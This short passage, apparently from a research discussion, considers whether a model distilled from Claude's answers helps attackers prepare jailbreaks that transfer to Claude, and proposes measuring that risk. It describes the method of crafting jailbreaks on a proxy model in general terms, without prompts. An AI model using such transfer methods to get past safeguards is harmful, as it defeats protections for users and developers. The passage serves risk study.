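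Missing safeguards could make the distilled model less useful for practising attacks on Claude. If it rarely refuses, almost any wording will succeed on it, and the attacker learns little about which wording would get past Claude. Ball and colleagues' comparison of suffixes built on Llama and Qwen is consistent with this.

Even a modest improvement could matter if the laboratory publishes the distilled model's parameters, because other attackers could then prepare jailbreaks on that model without querying Claude. Researchers could measure this risk by building jailbreaks on a public model before and after training it on a closed model's answers, and comparing how often each set works on the closed model.
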